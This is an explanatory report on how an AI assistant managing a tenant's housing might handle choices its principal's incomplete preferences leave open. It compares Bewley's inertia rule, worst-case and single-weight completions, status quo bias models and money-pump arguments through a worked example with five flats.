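# Should an AI assistant leave things as they are when its principal's preferences do not settle a choice?

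## What does it mean for a person's preferences to be silent?

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks for someone, such as making bookings and purchases, answering letters, and renewing contracts. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. Few principals spell out everything they want, so the assistant has to work from what it knows of their preferences, meaning which outcomes they would rather have than others.

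Sometimes what an assistant knows about its principal's preferences is not enough to rank the options. For example, a tenant has asked for a cheap flat and a short commute. A cheaper flat comes up further from work, and nothing the assistant has learned about the tenant settles whether to move. This report uses "silence" for any such case. The economist Truman Bewley proposed an inertia rule for people who cannot rank their options, under which they keep the status quo unless an alternative is better by every admissible reading of their preferences. An assistant could follow the same rule on a principal's behalf. Whether it should depends partly on what causes the silence.

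Economists describe a person's preferences by whether the person finds one option at least as good as another. Someone who finds x at least as good as y, but not the reverse, prefers x to y. Someone who finds each at least as good as the other is indifferent and values them equally. If the person finds neither at least as good as the other, their preferences have a gap, which means they neither prefer one option nor are indifferent. The completeness axiom rules out gaps. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) observe that economists often define rationality itself as completeness plus transitivity. Transitivity requires that someone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z.

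Completeness had doubters from the beginning, including some founders of the theory that rests on it. *Consequences of comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2021) quotes John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who thought it "very dubious" that the idealisation was appropriate, and Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and found it hard to accept even as a norm.

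Ignorance is something else again. Here the principal does have a preference, and the assistant does not know it.

### A tenant and five flats

Suppose the assistant manages the tenant's housing. It watches the listings and has authority to give notice and sign a lease. It scores every flat from 0 to 10 on cheapness and on commute, with higher scores better, and combines the two scores into w × cheapness + (1 − w) × commute, where w is the weight on cheapness. The tenant's past choices and remarks rule out any w below 0.3 or above 0.7 but do not narrow it further. Every w from 0.3 to 0.7 is an admissible weighting, a way of trading off the tenant's aims that is consistent with everything the tenant prefers.

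The range can be expressed as swaps. The tenant would certainly give up one point of commute for two and a half points of cheapness, and certainly not for a third of a point. Between roughly 0.43 and 2.33 points, the tenant's preferences do not settle whether to swap. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, describes people in much this way, as having a band of acceptable rates of exchange instead of the single rate in textbook accounts.

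The tenant now lives in S. Four other flats are on the market.

| Flat | Cheapness | Commute | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.7 | Lead over S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (current) | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | – |
| A | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 5w − 2 |
| A-plus | 8.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5w − 1.8 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3 − 5w |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 1 + w |

The assistant can turn a range of weights into a ranking by requiring unanimity, so that one flat counts as better than another only if it scores higher under every admissible weighting. Each flat's lead over another is linear in w, so checking the two ends of the range is enough. C leads S by between 1.3 and 1.7 points, so C is better and the preferences settle that choice. A's lead over S runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and changes sign at w = 0.4, which leaves A and S unranked. B and S are also unranked, because B's lead over S changes sign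 at w = 0.6. C is still not the best flat overall, because B scores higher than C at any weight below one third.

Economic theory uses the same construction in general form. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, Aumann's version replaces the standard theory's single utility function with a set of them, and ranks p above q only if every function in the set does. Bewley's version instead uses a set of probability estimates, and p must be better than q under all of them. If the set has only one member, there are no gaps in the ranking and the result is the standard theory.

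Giving each option a single score cannot represent a gap in a person's preferences, because A's score must be higher than, lower than or equal to S's. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise this objection to the common practice of training AI systems on a reward function, which attaches one number to each outcome. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. To represent such a person's preferences, they suggest, among other devices, scores with several components or scores that are intervals.

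The range of weights a person gives to competing considerations may also depend on how much is at stake. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, imagines an urn from which fifteen draws have produced nine black balls. On that evidence, a person might gladly take a bet that wins $15 on black and loses $10 on white, yet have no settled preference about the same bet at $1.5 million and $1 million. Hill writes about confidence in beliefs, but the same may well be true of trade-offs. A tenant who would readily accept a longer commute for lower rent in a one-month sublet could have no view on that trade in a five-year lease.

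### The small-improvement test

Slightly improving one option can show whether the tenant has a gap between A and S or values them equally. A-plus is A with 0.2 added to both scores, so it beats A at every weight. If the tenant were indifferent between A and S, A-plus would also beat S. But A-plus leads S by 5w − 1.8, which runs from −0.3 to 1.7 over the range of weights, so the two are still unranked. If that range describes the tenant's own mind, the tenant has a gap between A and S.

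A tenant whose weight is exactly 0.4 is indifferent between A and S, because both score 5.0. Even a slight change breaks this tie, so A-plus, which scores 5.2, beats S. The first tenant has a gap in preferences instead, and A would have to improve by more than half a point on both scores before that tenant preferred it to S.

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the version about preferences back to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954, through R. Duncan Luce and Ronald de Sousa. Raz's example concerns the value of the careers, not the person's preference between them. What a person prefers can differ from what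 is better, and an assistant acting for someone has to deal with their preferences.

*Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) identifies the exact assumption on which the test depends. The test shows a gap if and only if the person's preferences over the three options meet this condition: whoever prefers A-plus to A, and is indifferent between A and S, prefers A-plus to S. A tenant could violate this condition. They may easily see that A-plus is better than A, because it is the same kind of flat and better on both counts, but overlook the difference of 0.2 when comparing either flat with one as different as S. They might then judge both A and A-plus equal to S. These preferences are complete and contain no cycle, yet they produce the pattern that the test counts as a gap. The pattern is therefore good evidence of a gap in someone whose other judgements are coherent,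 and weaker evidence in someone who overlooks small differences.

Philosophers also disagree about what explains the pattern. Some attribute it to vagueness. On their view, it may be neither true nor false that one career is better, just as it is neither true nor false that some people are bald. Ruth Chang holds that the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. Which account is right makes little difference to an assistant, because on both of them a slight improvement can leave the choice open. Whether there is a hidden fact about what the principal prefers matters much more.

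### Three sources of silence

The range from 0.3 to 0.7 can describe two different tenants. One has no exact rate of exchange between rent and travel. The other has an exact rate, say w = 0.6, but has never told the assistant. A is better than S by a full point for the second tenant, who loses that point if the assistant unknowingly leaves things as they are. The assistant can't miss such a fact about the first tenant, because there isn't one. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete (2018)* applies this distinction to models, which may leave options unranked either because the person lacks a clear preference or because the modeller lacks the information to fill in the ranking.

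The small-improvement test does not help here if the assistant relies on its own knowledge, because an assistant that knows only the range cannot rank A-plus against S for either tenant. The assistant has to ask the tenant to compare them. Even then, the test can distinguish a gap from indifference, but it cannot distinguish a gap from a preference the tenant has yet to discover.

Research on AI systems often assumes that a missing preference exists but is unknown. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested language models on tasks that included choosing an apartment for a group. In the preference tasks, they hid one comparison from a full ranking. This left two completions, which are full rankings that keep every known preference and fill in the missing one. The model should act if some option is acceptable under both completions, and otherwise ask about the comparison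 that matters. This is sensible where a true ranking exists and someone can report it. When there is a gap, meaning the person's preferences don't rank the two options, there are still completions, but none of them is the true ranking, and asking about the missing comparison may get only "I can't say" as an answer.

Silence can also arise because the instruction never covered the case. The tenant asked for something cheap and close to work. Then the landlord of S offers £3,000 to anyone who leaves by the end of the month, or a flat comes up that allows dogs. The tenant may already have a view about dogs that the assistant merely doesn't know, or may never have considered the matter and have no view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values instead of finding them ready-made. If so, a question from the assistant may prompt the tenant to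 form a new preference. Apart from how the tenant would rank the options, an uncovered case also raises the question of whether the tenant meant the assistant to decide this sort of thing at all.

The right remedy depends on why the preferences are silent. If the tenant has a preference that the assistant doesn't know, the assistant may find it by asking or by looking through old messages, and a guess can be right or wrong. If the tenant's preferences have a gap, more information about the flats may not help. Mandler stresses that gaps need not come from complexity or a lack of information, and Nielsen and Rigotti warn that informing people is wasted effort if they lack a preference rather than information. If the instruction doesn't cover the choice, the assistant has to settle the limits of its job before it considers weights. A choice can also be blocked when the preferences are clear.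 Li and colleagues point out that if no flat meets both the tenant's budget and maximum commute, learning more about preferences cannot produce one, and the tenant has to relax a requirement.

### Do people really have gaps?

It is hard to test whether a person's preferences are complete, because an experiment that makes people choose will always get a choice. Nielsen and Rigotti avoided this problem with a design that resembles delegation to an assistant. They asked 639 people to compare pairs of money gambles, 50 comparisons in all. Participants could say that they preferred one gamble, preferred the other, ranked them exactly the same, or didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm then used the answers to pick a gamble for each participant in a question they had never seen, ignoring every pair marked "don't know". Participants therefore had some reason to answer "don't know" when they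 did not want the algorithm to rely on a comparison.

Of these participants, 39 percent flagged at least one pair, but the flags covered only about 3 percent of comparisons. Participants seemed to distinguish these flags from indifference. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93 percent answered "exactly the same" and fewer than 1 percent "don't know". They also tended to report indifference between similar gambles and to answer "don't know" for dissimilar ones. A is cheap and remote, while S is middling in both price and distance, so they are the kind of dissimilar pair where one would look for a gap in preferences.

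In another treatment, with complicated or partly concealed payoffs, 76 percent answered "don't know" at least once. That figure is weaker evidence of gaps, since some of these people lacked facts about the gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti also count a hidden gap when a participant stated a clear preference and then reversed it when forced to choose. Nearly everyone has a gap if those cases are included. But slips and changes of mind would also produce reversals, so 39 percent is the safer estimate.

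In another experiment, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2014) offered people real goods and let some of them defer choosing at a small cost (*Choice, Deferral and Consistency*). The choices this group made were generally more consistent than those of participants who had to choose every time, as one would expect if some forced choices express no preference. But people may also defer because their preferences are unstable, because they like flexibility, or because working out what they want takes effort (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025, *Difficult Decisions*).

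They tried to exclude such explanations in their own experiment, in which 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger and could split the bet. Indifference could explain 32 percent of the rounds in which people split it, and hedging against uncertainty another 38 percent. The remaining 30 percent fitted neither explanation, nor any of the broad class of complete preferences that the researchers considered. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, likewise found that about half of their subjects behaved as a model of Bewley's type predicts. Both experiments concern uncertain beliefs, whereas the tenant's difficulty is one of taste. The gambles are closer to the tenant's case, because participants who were sure of the odds answered "don't know" nearly as often as the others (36 percent did so at least once, against 43 percent).

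Indifference is also common. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose more than one item from menus of consumer goods. Most of those whose choices came close to maximising a utility function were indifferent between some items, typically in more than three cases. An assistant that treated every hesitation as a gap in the person's preferences would also make mistakes.

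For AI systems, the practical worry is how they learn preferences. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and train on the replies. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons (2026)* objects that a forced comparison gives a choice made in conflict or indifference the same authority as a decisive judgement. An assistant trained or briefed in this way may confidently rank A over S even though the tenant never did.

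Dorr and colleagues hold that everyone's preferences are complete, so there are no gaps, though they admit that almost everyone else disagrees. Their argument starts from language. To prefer tea to coffee, they say, is to like tea more than coffee, and if two things both have a place in a comparison of "more" and "less", then either one is more so or they are equally so. A tenant with any preferences about A and any about S must therefore like one of them more or like them equally. On their view, an apparent gap is a preference or an indifference that the person cannot detect, and the small-improvement argument wrongly infers that a preference doesn't exist because it isn't known.

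The experiments do not refute this. A person with an undetected preference would also answer "I don't know how I rank" them, and might well split a bet. The argument is weakest at its first step. One can accept that "more" and "less" work as Dorr and colleagues describe and still doubt that preference, in the sense that matters for acting on someone's behalf, is only degree of liking. They note that the common view of preference as a judgement about which option is better leaves room for gaps. If they are right, though, then whenever the principal's preferences seem silent, there is a preference the assistant doesn't know, and a guess could get it right. In hard cases the principal doesn't know it either, so asking helps less than one might think, since the tenant may be no better placed to answer than the assistant.

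### What the assistant can do

When the tenant's preferences don't rank S and A, the assistant can stay with S, as Bewley's rule prescribes. It can pick, either by tossing a coin or by using a fixed tie-break such as taking the newest listing. It can also guess, by choosing one weight and acting on the complete ranking that results. At w = 0.5, A scores 5.5 against 5.0 for S, so the tenant moves. But B also scores 5.5 at that weight, which implies that the tenant is indifferent between A and B, and there is no evidence for that. Hill distinguishes between completing preferences using only what a person is sure enough of for the stakes at hand and completing them using hunches as well. An assistant that guesses has to decide how far to rely on hunches.

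Or the assistant can hand the choice back by asking the tenant, which is a form of deferral. Deferral favours S, because the tenant goes on living there while thinking it over, and someone else may take A in the meantime.

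## What does Bewley's inertia rule say?

Bewley devised his rule for people who have to act without knowing the odds, not for people who can't decide how to weigh rent against travel. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty* (Dana and Riedel, 2010) illustrates the difference with car accidents, for which there are stable figures, and the chance that a firm with a weak credit rating will go bankrupt next year, for which there are none.

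Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) makes this distinction precise. It drops the completeness axiom and adds an inertia assumption, under which there is a status quo and a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it.

In place of a single probability for each event, the person has a set P of estimates. Write u(f) for the utility of whatever option f turns out to yield, and Eₚ[u(f)] for its expected value under the estimate p. Then:

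f is better than g if and only if Eₚ[u(f)] > Eₚ[u(g)] for every p in P.

If s is the status quo, the person chooses f over s only if f is better than s in this sense. This inertia assumption is separate from the formula, which determines only which options the person can compare. Someone could accept the formula and still toss a coin when it leaves f and s unranked, but under the inertia assumption they keep s.

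### Refusing both sides of a bet

Suppose a new railway station may open near the tenant's home next year, and the tenant can say only that the probability p is between 0.4 and 0.6. A friend offers a bet in which the tenant wins £10 if the station opens and loses £10 if it doesn't. If utility is proportional to money, the expected gain in pounds is 20p − 10, which ranges from −£2 to £2. The bet is better than no bet under only some of these estimates, so the tenant refuses. The friend then offers the opposite bet, with an expected gain of 10 − 20p. This also ranges from −£2 to £2, so the tenant refuses again.

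Someone with a single probability would accept one side of the bet or the other, unless that probability were exactly 0.5, in which case an extra penny would make either side attractive. The tenant needs a prize of more than £15, because at the least favourable estimate the £10 loss has a probability of 0.6 and the win only 0.4.

Suppose a ticket pays £10 if the station opens. The tenant would buy it for less than £4 and sell it for more than £6. At £5, a tenant without the ticket won't buy it, and a tenant who has it won't sell. Two tenants with the same beliefs and tastes can therefore end up with different things just because one of them started with the ticket. If they both put the probability of the station opening at 0.55 instead, both would end up with the ticket.

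People sometimes behave like this. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, cites an experiment in which Roca and colleagues gave people a bet with unknown odds and let them exchange it for one with known odds. Participants tended to keep the bet they had, even though people usually avoid bets with unknown odds.

### Bewley's case for staying

Bewley's paper was published in 2002 as *Knightian decision theory. I*. A short review describes its central problem as making the inertia assumption precise and defending it as rational, and says he offers three versions of the assumption. So Bewley did not mean inertia only as a description of how people behave. But he could defend inertia as rational without showing that reason requires it of everyone.

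Bewley defends the rule by first arguing that it is not irrational to have incomplete preferences. According to Dana and Riedel, he also reasons that a person without inertia might trade what they own for something they cannot compare with it, and that inertia rules out such unmotivated bets.

This is persuasive up to a point, but a tenant who has no reason to prefer A to S has no reason to prefer S to A either. Staying in S follows only if a change needs a justification and leaving things alone does not. That premise is natural enough in a market, where people keep what they own if nobody trades. Dana and Riedel find that a market of people with Bewley's preferences usually has infinitely many equilibria, and that in many of them people hold plans they cannot compare with what they started with. Inertia helps theorists by ruling those equilibria out, but that does not give the tenant a reason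 to stay in S.

Inertia is an extra weight on the status quo that remains after the assistant has counted every drawback of moving, so the expense and effort of a move don't justify it either. If a van costs £500 and packing takes a weekend, both belong in A's scores, and they may make S the better flat outright. Another defence of inertia, that it protects people from a run of swaps that leaves them worse off, applies only to a series of choices.

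### From probabilities to weightings

To apply the rule to flats, the assistant replaces the set of probabilities with the range of admissible weightings, and expected utility with a flat's score under each weighting. The assistant therefore moves the tenant from S to C if C is available. If A is the only alternative, the tenant stays, because a single admissible weighting under which A is worse blocks the move, however small the loss. This holds even though A could be better than S by as much as 1.5 points and worse by at most 0.5.

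The starting point matters here, as it did with the ticket. If the tenant already lived in A, the assistant would not move them to S. C would still be an improvement, since it beats A by 0.2 to 1.8 points.

A small difference in the definition of unanimity can also change the result. Bewley requires the alternative to be strictly better every time. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, require it to be at least as good every time and strictly better at least once. C and A-plus both score 6.7 at w = 0.7, and C scores higher at every other weight in the range. A tenant in A-plus would therefore stay there under Bewley's version and move to C under the other. The weaker requirement looks preferable for an assistant, because no admissible reading of the tenant's preferences ranks A-plus above C.

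Gilboa and colleagues modeled gaps in beliefs and left out gaps in tastes, though they thought their approach might extend to tastes. The two kinds of gap can be hard to separate. In one of their examples, someone renting a car hesitates between a small one that is easy to park and a larger one that is comfortable on long trips, partly because their travel plans are unsettled. In another, a diner at a familiar restaurant can't decide between steak and lobster. A tenant who might change jobs is more like the car renter than the diner, and an assistant could narrow the range by finding out about the job.

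### Filling gaps by the worst case

The main alternative to inertia starts from the fact that a person will eventually make a decision, even if their preferences don't settle it. Gilboa and colleagues therefore use two standards of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if the person could convince any reasonable person that it is right, given their own goals. It is subjectively rational if nobody could convince them that it is wrong. They represent objective rationality by unanimity, which leaves some options unranked against each other, and subjective rationality by a complete ranking.

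Two conditions connect the standards. Consistency requires that the complete ranking never contradict a comparison that the person can justify to others. Caution requires the person to choose a certain option over an uncertain one unless they can justify the claim that the uncertain one is at least as good. Together with some standard background axioms, these conditions imply that the person ranks every option by its lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities, so the worst case decides any comparison that they can't justify to others.

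The ticket is worth £4 at worst, so someone who follows the worst-case rule would sell it for £5 and would decline to buy it for £5. They end up with the money whether they started with the money or the ticket. Under inertia, they keep whichever they started with. The two rules agree when the status quo is a sure thing. S resembles a sure thing because it scores 5.0 at every weight. A's lowest score is 4.5, so the worst-case rule, like inertia, keeps a tenant who lives in S there. But the worst-case rule would also move a tenant from A to S, and inertia would not.

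So keeping the status quo is not always the cautious choice. Dana and Riedel compare the worst-case rule with the inertia rule in an economy where individual incomes are uncertain but their total is not, so people could insure one another completely. People who follow the worst-case rule insure completely. People who follow the inertia rule insure fully against events with known odds, but if the uncertainty is large enough, they may not insure at all against events with unknown odds. Each of them has some optimistic estimate under which their own uncertain income is better than the insurance, and they refuse the trade if even one estimate favors keeping what they have.

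When the gaps are in tastes, the worst-case rule's choice can depend on where a scale begins. Suppose the assistant scores commutes from 10 to 20 instead of from 0 to 10, which adds 10 points to every flat's commute score. S now scores 12.0 at w = 0.3 and 8.0 at w = 0.7, while A scores 11.5 and 9.5. A's worst score is now higher than S's, so the worst-case rule switches from S to A, although nothing about the flats or the tenant has changed. The change doesn't affect inertia, which compares two flats at the same weight, so the added points cancel. An assistant that compared worst cases would first need to justify where each scale begins.

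Gilboa and colleagues themselves call Caution extreme. Imagine a bet that pays 1 in every possible situation except one, where it loses a tiny amount. A person with no information about the probabilities cannot rule out that the bad situation is certain to occur, so Caution favours a sure payoff of zero. Inertia gives the same answer when zero is the status quo. Under both rules, one unfavourable estimate is enough to reject the alternative, so the result depends heavily on which estimates or weightings the assistant treats as admissible. If it admits nearly all of them, the tenant will nearly always stay where they are.

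Gilboa and colleagues suggest another way to fill gaps, which is to pick one probability from the set and use it throughout. This corresponds to guessing a weight for the tenant. In *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, Valenzuela-Stookey (2020) studies options that are too complicated to value exactly, and describes both a cautious completion and a "reckless" one, which values each option at an upper bound. A scores at most 6.5 and S at most 5.0, so a reckless assistant would give notice on S.

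Treating unranked options as tied gives every pair a ranking, but the rankings may not be consistent with each other. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes a model of this sort, due to Lehrer and Teper, in which one option counts as at least as good as another if it is so under at least one probability in the set. In the flats example, A is at least as good as S (at w = 0.7) and S is at least as good as A-plus (at w = 0.3), yet A is worse than A-plus at every weight.

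### Deriving the rule from choices

Bewley assumed gaps in people's preferences and inertia, and worked out how people would choose. Later economists worked in the opposite direction, from the observation that people favour what they already have. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch, about half of the participants chose a good when they started with nothing, but around 90 percent kept it when they received it first. In *Rational choice with status quo bias*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2005) built a theory of choice that allows for this bias and includes the standard theory as a special case.

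Their later paper gives a simpler set of axioms, equivalent to the earlier ones when the number of options is finite. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, assume three things:

- As long as the status quo stays the same, a person's choices are consistent from one list of options to another. Someone who picks C from a long list still picks it from a shorter list that includes it.
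- Being the status quo can only help an option. Someone who would leave S for C would choose C, and nothing else, from the same list if they already had C.
- A status quo that is bad enough has no influence. If declining two job offers means becoming homeless, the person chooses between the jobs as though there were no status quo.

These assumptions imply that the person behaves as if they had a list of criteria. They leave the status quo only for an option that is at least as good on every criterion. Among such options they take the one with the highest total, and when there is no status quo they take the option with the highest total. This is very close to Bewley's rule, with criteria in place of probabilities. Ortoleva proves a similar result for choices under uncertainty, where the criteria are again probabilities.

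These results make inertia look less like a requirement of reason. Masatlioglu and Ok describe theirs as a model of bounded rationality, in which the status quo psychologically limits what a person will consider. Suppose the tenant's criteria are the scores at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7. The two scores add up to 10.0 for S and 11.0 for A, so a tenant with no home yet would choose A, while one who lives in S would stay there. In this model the tenant has a complete ranking but living in S keeps them from acting on it, so an assistant that copied their inertia would be copying a bias.

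Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model*, explains the same conduct without any such ranking. In his model a person has a single incomplete set of preferences, which does not vary with the status quo. They leave the status quo only for an option that they prefer to it and that nothing else on offer beats. An assistant could not tell which model is right by watching the tenant stay in S. It would have to find out what the tenant chooses, or whether they can choose at all, when neither flat is already theirs.

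Bewley's model also has more flexible competitors as a description of behaviour. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) presents one that, when the status quo is a sure thing, can explain every pattern of choice that Bewley's can and some that Bewley's can't.

### Several improvements, or no status quo

Suppose another flat, D, comes up at the same rent as S but much closer to work, scoring 5 for cheapness and 9 for commute. D scores 1.2 to 2.8 points more than S, so it is better than S, as C is. But C and D are unranked, because C scores higher than D only when w is above 0.6. The inertia rule permits the assistant to leave S but gives it no way to choose between C and D. Ortoleva points out that incomplete preferences alone cannot rank the options that beat the status quo.

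The additions that economists have proposed can lead to different choices. With the same two criteria as before, Masatlioglu and Ok's totals are 13.0 for C and 14.0 for D, so the tenant moves to D. In their proofs, Dana and Riedel measure the smallest gain over the status quo across all the probabilities. This is 1.3 for C and 1.2 for D, so the tenant moves to C. In one version of his model, Ortoleva ranks the improvements by a single probability from inside the set. The tenant would have to choose a weight, which is a guess, but a fairly safe one, since both flats are better than S at every admissible weight.

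The rule helps less when the tenant has no home at all. Gerasimou distinguishes a specific status quo, which is an option of the same kind as the others, from a non-specific one. Someone who holds one insurance policy and is considering two others has a specific status quo, while for someone uninsured who is considering all three, the status quo is having no insurance. In his model, the uninsured person puts off choosing if they cannot rank any of the policies against each other. Otherwise they choose a policy that they rank above at least one other and below none.

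A tenant without a home who is offered A and B would therefore defer, because those two are unranked. If A-plus is added to the list, the tenant takes it, because it beats A and nothing beats it. B is ruled out because it doesn't beat either of the others. Gerasimou means this rule to describe how people behave, and in experiments, adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the one that beats it. But it would be a poor rule for an assistant, since A's presence on the list is no evidence of whether the tenant would rather have A-plus or B.

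An assistant could try to apply the inertia rule by treating "no flat" as the status quo. But if every flat is better than having nowhere to live, the rule allows any of them, and the assistant must still choose among them. If it defers instead, we should not infer that the tenant prefers having no home. Gerasimou (2012) warns against this inference in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*. A tenant might take C when the other flat is A, but take neither when the other flat is B. If "no flat" were an ordinary option, the tenant would seem to rank it below C in the first case and above C in the second, when in fact they just could not compare B and C.

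Gilboa and colleagues find the same difference in law. A criminal court that cannot establish guilt returns the default verdict of "not guilty", but a civil court dealing with two parties often has no obvious default, so it needs a way to decide between them even when the case is close.

Even when a default exists, someone has to identify it. Bewley assumes that a status quo exists, and Masatlioglu and Ok assume that an observer can see which option it is. This is easy for a bet, where the status quo is not betting. But if the tenant's lease on S ends in June, staying there means signing a new one, and the tenant has to leave if the assistant does nothing.

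## Over a series of choices, does staying put do better than picking?

An assistant that manages someone's housing for ten years will face many choices that the tenant's preferences don't settle. Each choice may be harmless by itself, because it goes against nothing the tenant prefers, yet together the choices can lead to a result the tenant would have refused. This is the best practical argument for staying put. It works well against an assistant that tosses a coin at every offer, but much less well against one that picks consistently.

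### Two swaps and a worse flat

Suppose the tenant lives in A-plus. B comes on the market, and later A does too. A-plus's score minus B's is 10w − 4.8, which ranges from −1.8 to 2.2 over the admissible weights, so the two are unranked. B's score minus A's is 5 − 10w, which ranges from 2 to −2, so they are also unranked. An assistant could accept both moves without either one going against the tenant's preferences, but the tenant would end up in A, which scores 0.2 less than A-plus at every weight.

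If the assistant tosses a fair coin whenever two flats are unranked, the tenant stays in A-plus half the time. In that case the assistant later turns down A without a toss, because A is worse than A-plus. Otherwise the tenant moves to B, and a second toss decides whether to go on to A. The tenant therefore has a one in two chance of staying in A-plus, a one in four chance of ending in B, and a one in four chance of ending in A.

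Philosophers call chains like this money pumps. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book by Johan Gustafsson, begins with a simpler case. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and when two cups taste the same they prefer the one with less sugar. They can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefer three. These preferences run in a circle, so a café could charge the drinker a penny for each of three exchanges and return the original cup at the end.

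The tenant's preferences are not cyclical. Ruth Chang suggested a chain like the tenant's in 1997, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley calls it "non-forcing" in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), because the person could refuse either swap without acting against any preference. But a tenant who decides by flipping a coin will eventually accept both swaps if the offers keep coming. Once in A, the tenant would pay something to return to A-plus, which is better at every weight, and the swaps could start again.

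### What inertia guarantees

*Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2021) studies a person who goes through a list of options, compares each with the one they currently hold, and keeps the current one whenever the two are incomparable. An assistant that applied inertia one offer at a time would do the same. In the chain above, it refuses B because B and A-plus are unranked, and then refuses A because A is worse than A-plus.

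It is easy to prove that this kind of inertia can never leave the tenant worse off than at the start. Call the first flat x₀ and the flats the tenant moves to x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. The assistant accepts a move only if the new flat scores higher at every admissible weight. So, for any admissible weight w:

score of x₀ at w < score of x₁ at w < … < score of xₙ at w.

The tenant either never leaves x₀ or ends up somewhere better at every weight. The proof holds for any number of offers, in any order, even if somebody arranged them to exploit the tenant.

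The same reasoning also guarantees that the tenant never ends up in a flat that is worse at every weight than one the assistant refused. Suppose the assistant refused flat X while the tenant lived in H, and the tenant ends up in F. F is either H or better than H at every weight. If X were better than F at every weight, it would also have been better than H at every weight, and the assistant would have accepted it.

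Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, define rational choice as something close to the first guarantee. They require only that the chosen option be at least as good as some reference option, and they offer this as an alternative to standard definitions that many people find too demanding. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that rational people who regard some options as incommensurate in value will reasonably keep the status quo as a rule of thumb.

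The guarantee is also useful to an assistant because it covers ignorance of the tenant's preferences as well as gaps in them. If the tenant has an exact weight that the assistant doesn't know, and it lies in the range, the tenant still ends up no worse off at that weight.

### Picking without a coin

Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, asks how people should choose when they have no preference. He shows that systematically randomising between noncomparable options can lead to a series of decisions that loses money, and that people can avoid this by deliberately selecting one of the options instead. Randomising between options of equal value causes no such loss.

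Indifference does not lead to the same problem in the flats example. A tenant whose weight is exactly 0.5 values A and B equally, at 5.5 each. A-plus scores 5.7, so this tenant prefers it to B and never takes the first step of the chain. The assistant would toss a coin only between A and B, and the tenant loses nothing either way.

With a gap, the harm comes from tossing a new coin at every offer. An assistant could instead toss one coin at the outset to decide whether to favour cheap flats or close ones, and stick to the result. The tenant then avoids ending up in A either way, by staying in A-plus if the assistant favours cheap flats, or by moving to B and then turning A down if it favours close ones.

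But a fixed tie-break isn't always safe. An assistant that always took the newest listing would move the tenant to B and then to A every time, which is worse than flipping a coin. A safe tie-break has to work like a completion, for example by using a single admissible weight for every choice. Every move then raises the score at that weight, and because A-plus scores higher than A at every admissible weight, no series of moves can lead from A-plus to A.

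So consistent picking also protects against a money pump, but inertia gives a stronger guarantee. An assistant that settled on w = 0.3 would move the tenant from A-plus to B. A tenant with a gap would lose nothing, because neither flat is better. But a tenant whose true weight was 0.7 would lose 2.2 points, since consistent picking guarantees only that the new flat is at least as good as the old one on some admissible reading. Inertia would have prevented that loss, but it would also have kept a tenant whose true weight was 0.3 from gaining 1.8 points.

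Relying on one weight also rules out compromises. Suppose the tenant lives in S, and A and B are both on the market. At any given weight, either A or B scores at least 5.5, so an assistant using one weight will always move the tenant out of S, which scores 5.0. Yet neither A nor B beats S at every weight. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley makes this objection to adopting a single completion. He thinks it can be rational to choose an option that is nearly the best on every reading and the best on none. S is hardly near the best at the ends of the range, where it trails by 1.5 points, so his objection would be stronger if S were a slightly better flat.

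Consistent picking has an advantage when there is no status quo to keep. Seamus Bradley discusses a puzzle, due to Brian Hedden, about a person who cannot compare two holidays. One box contains tickets for a safari and another contains tickets for a scuba trip. On Monday the person puts $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday they choose one box to keep. The $50 is too little to settle the choice, so if they put it in the safari box, they still have no preference between the boxes on Tuesday. But if they then choose the scuba trip, they end up $50 worse off than if they had put the money in that box.

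Inertia can't guide the choice on Tuesday, because the person holds neither box. In Seamus Bradley's solution, putting the money in with the safari commits the person to taking the safari. Their preferences haven't changed and still don't settle the choice, but they have to pick something, and a policy of picking in line with earlier picks prevents this sort of waste. An assistant booking the holiday could follow the same policy without concluding that its principal prefers the safari.

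### A chain that inertia cuts short

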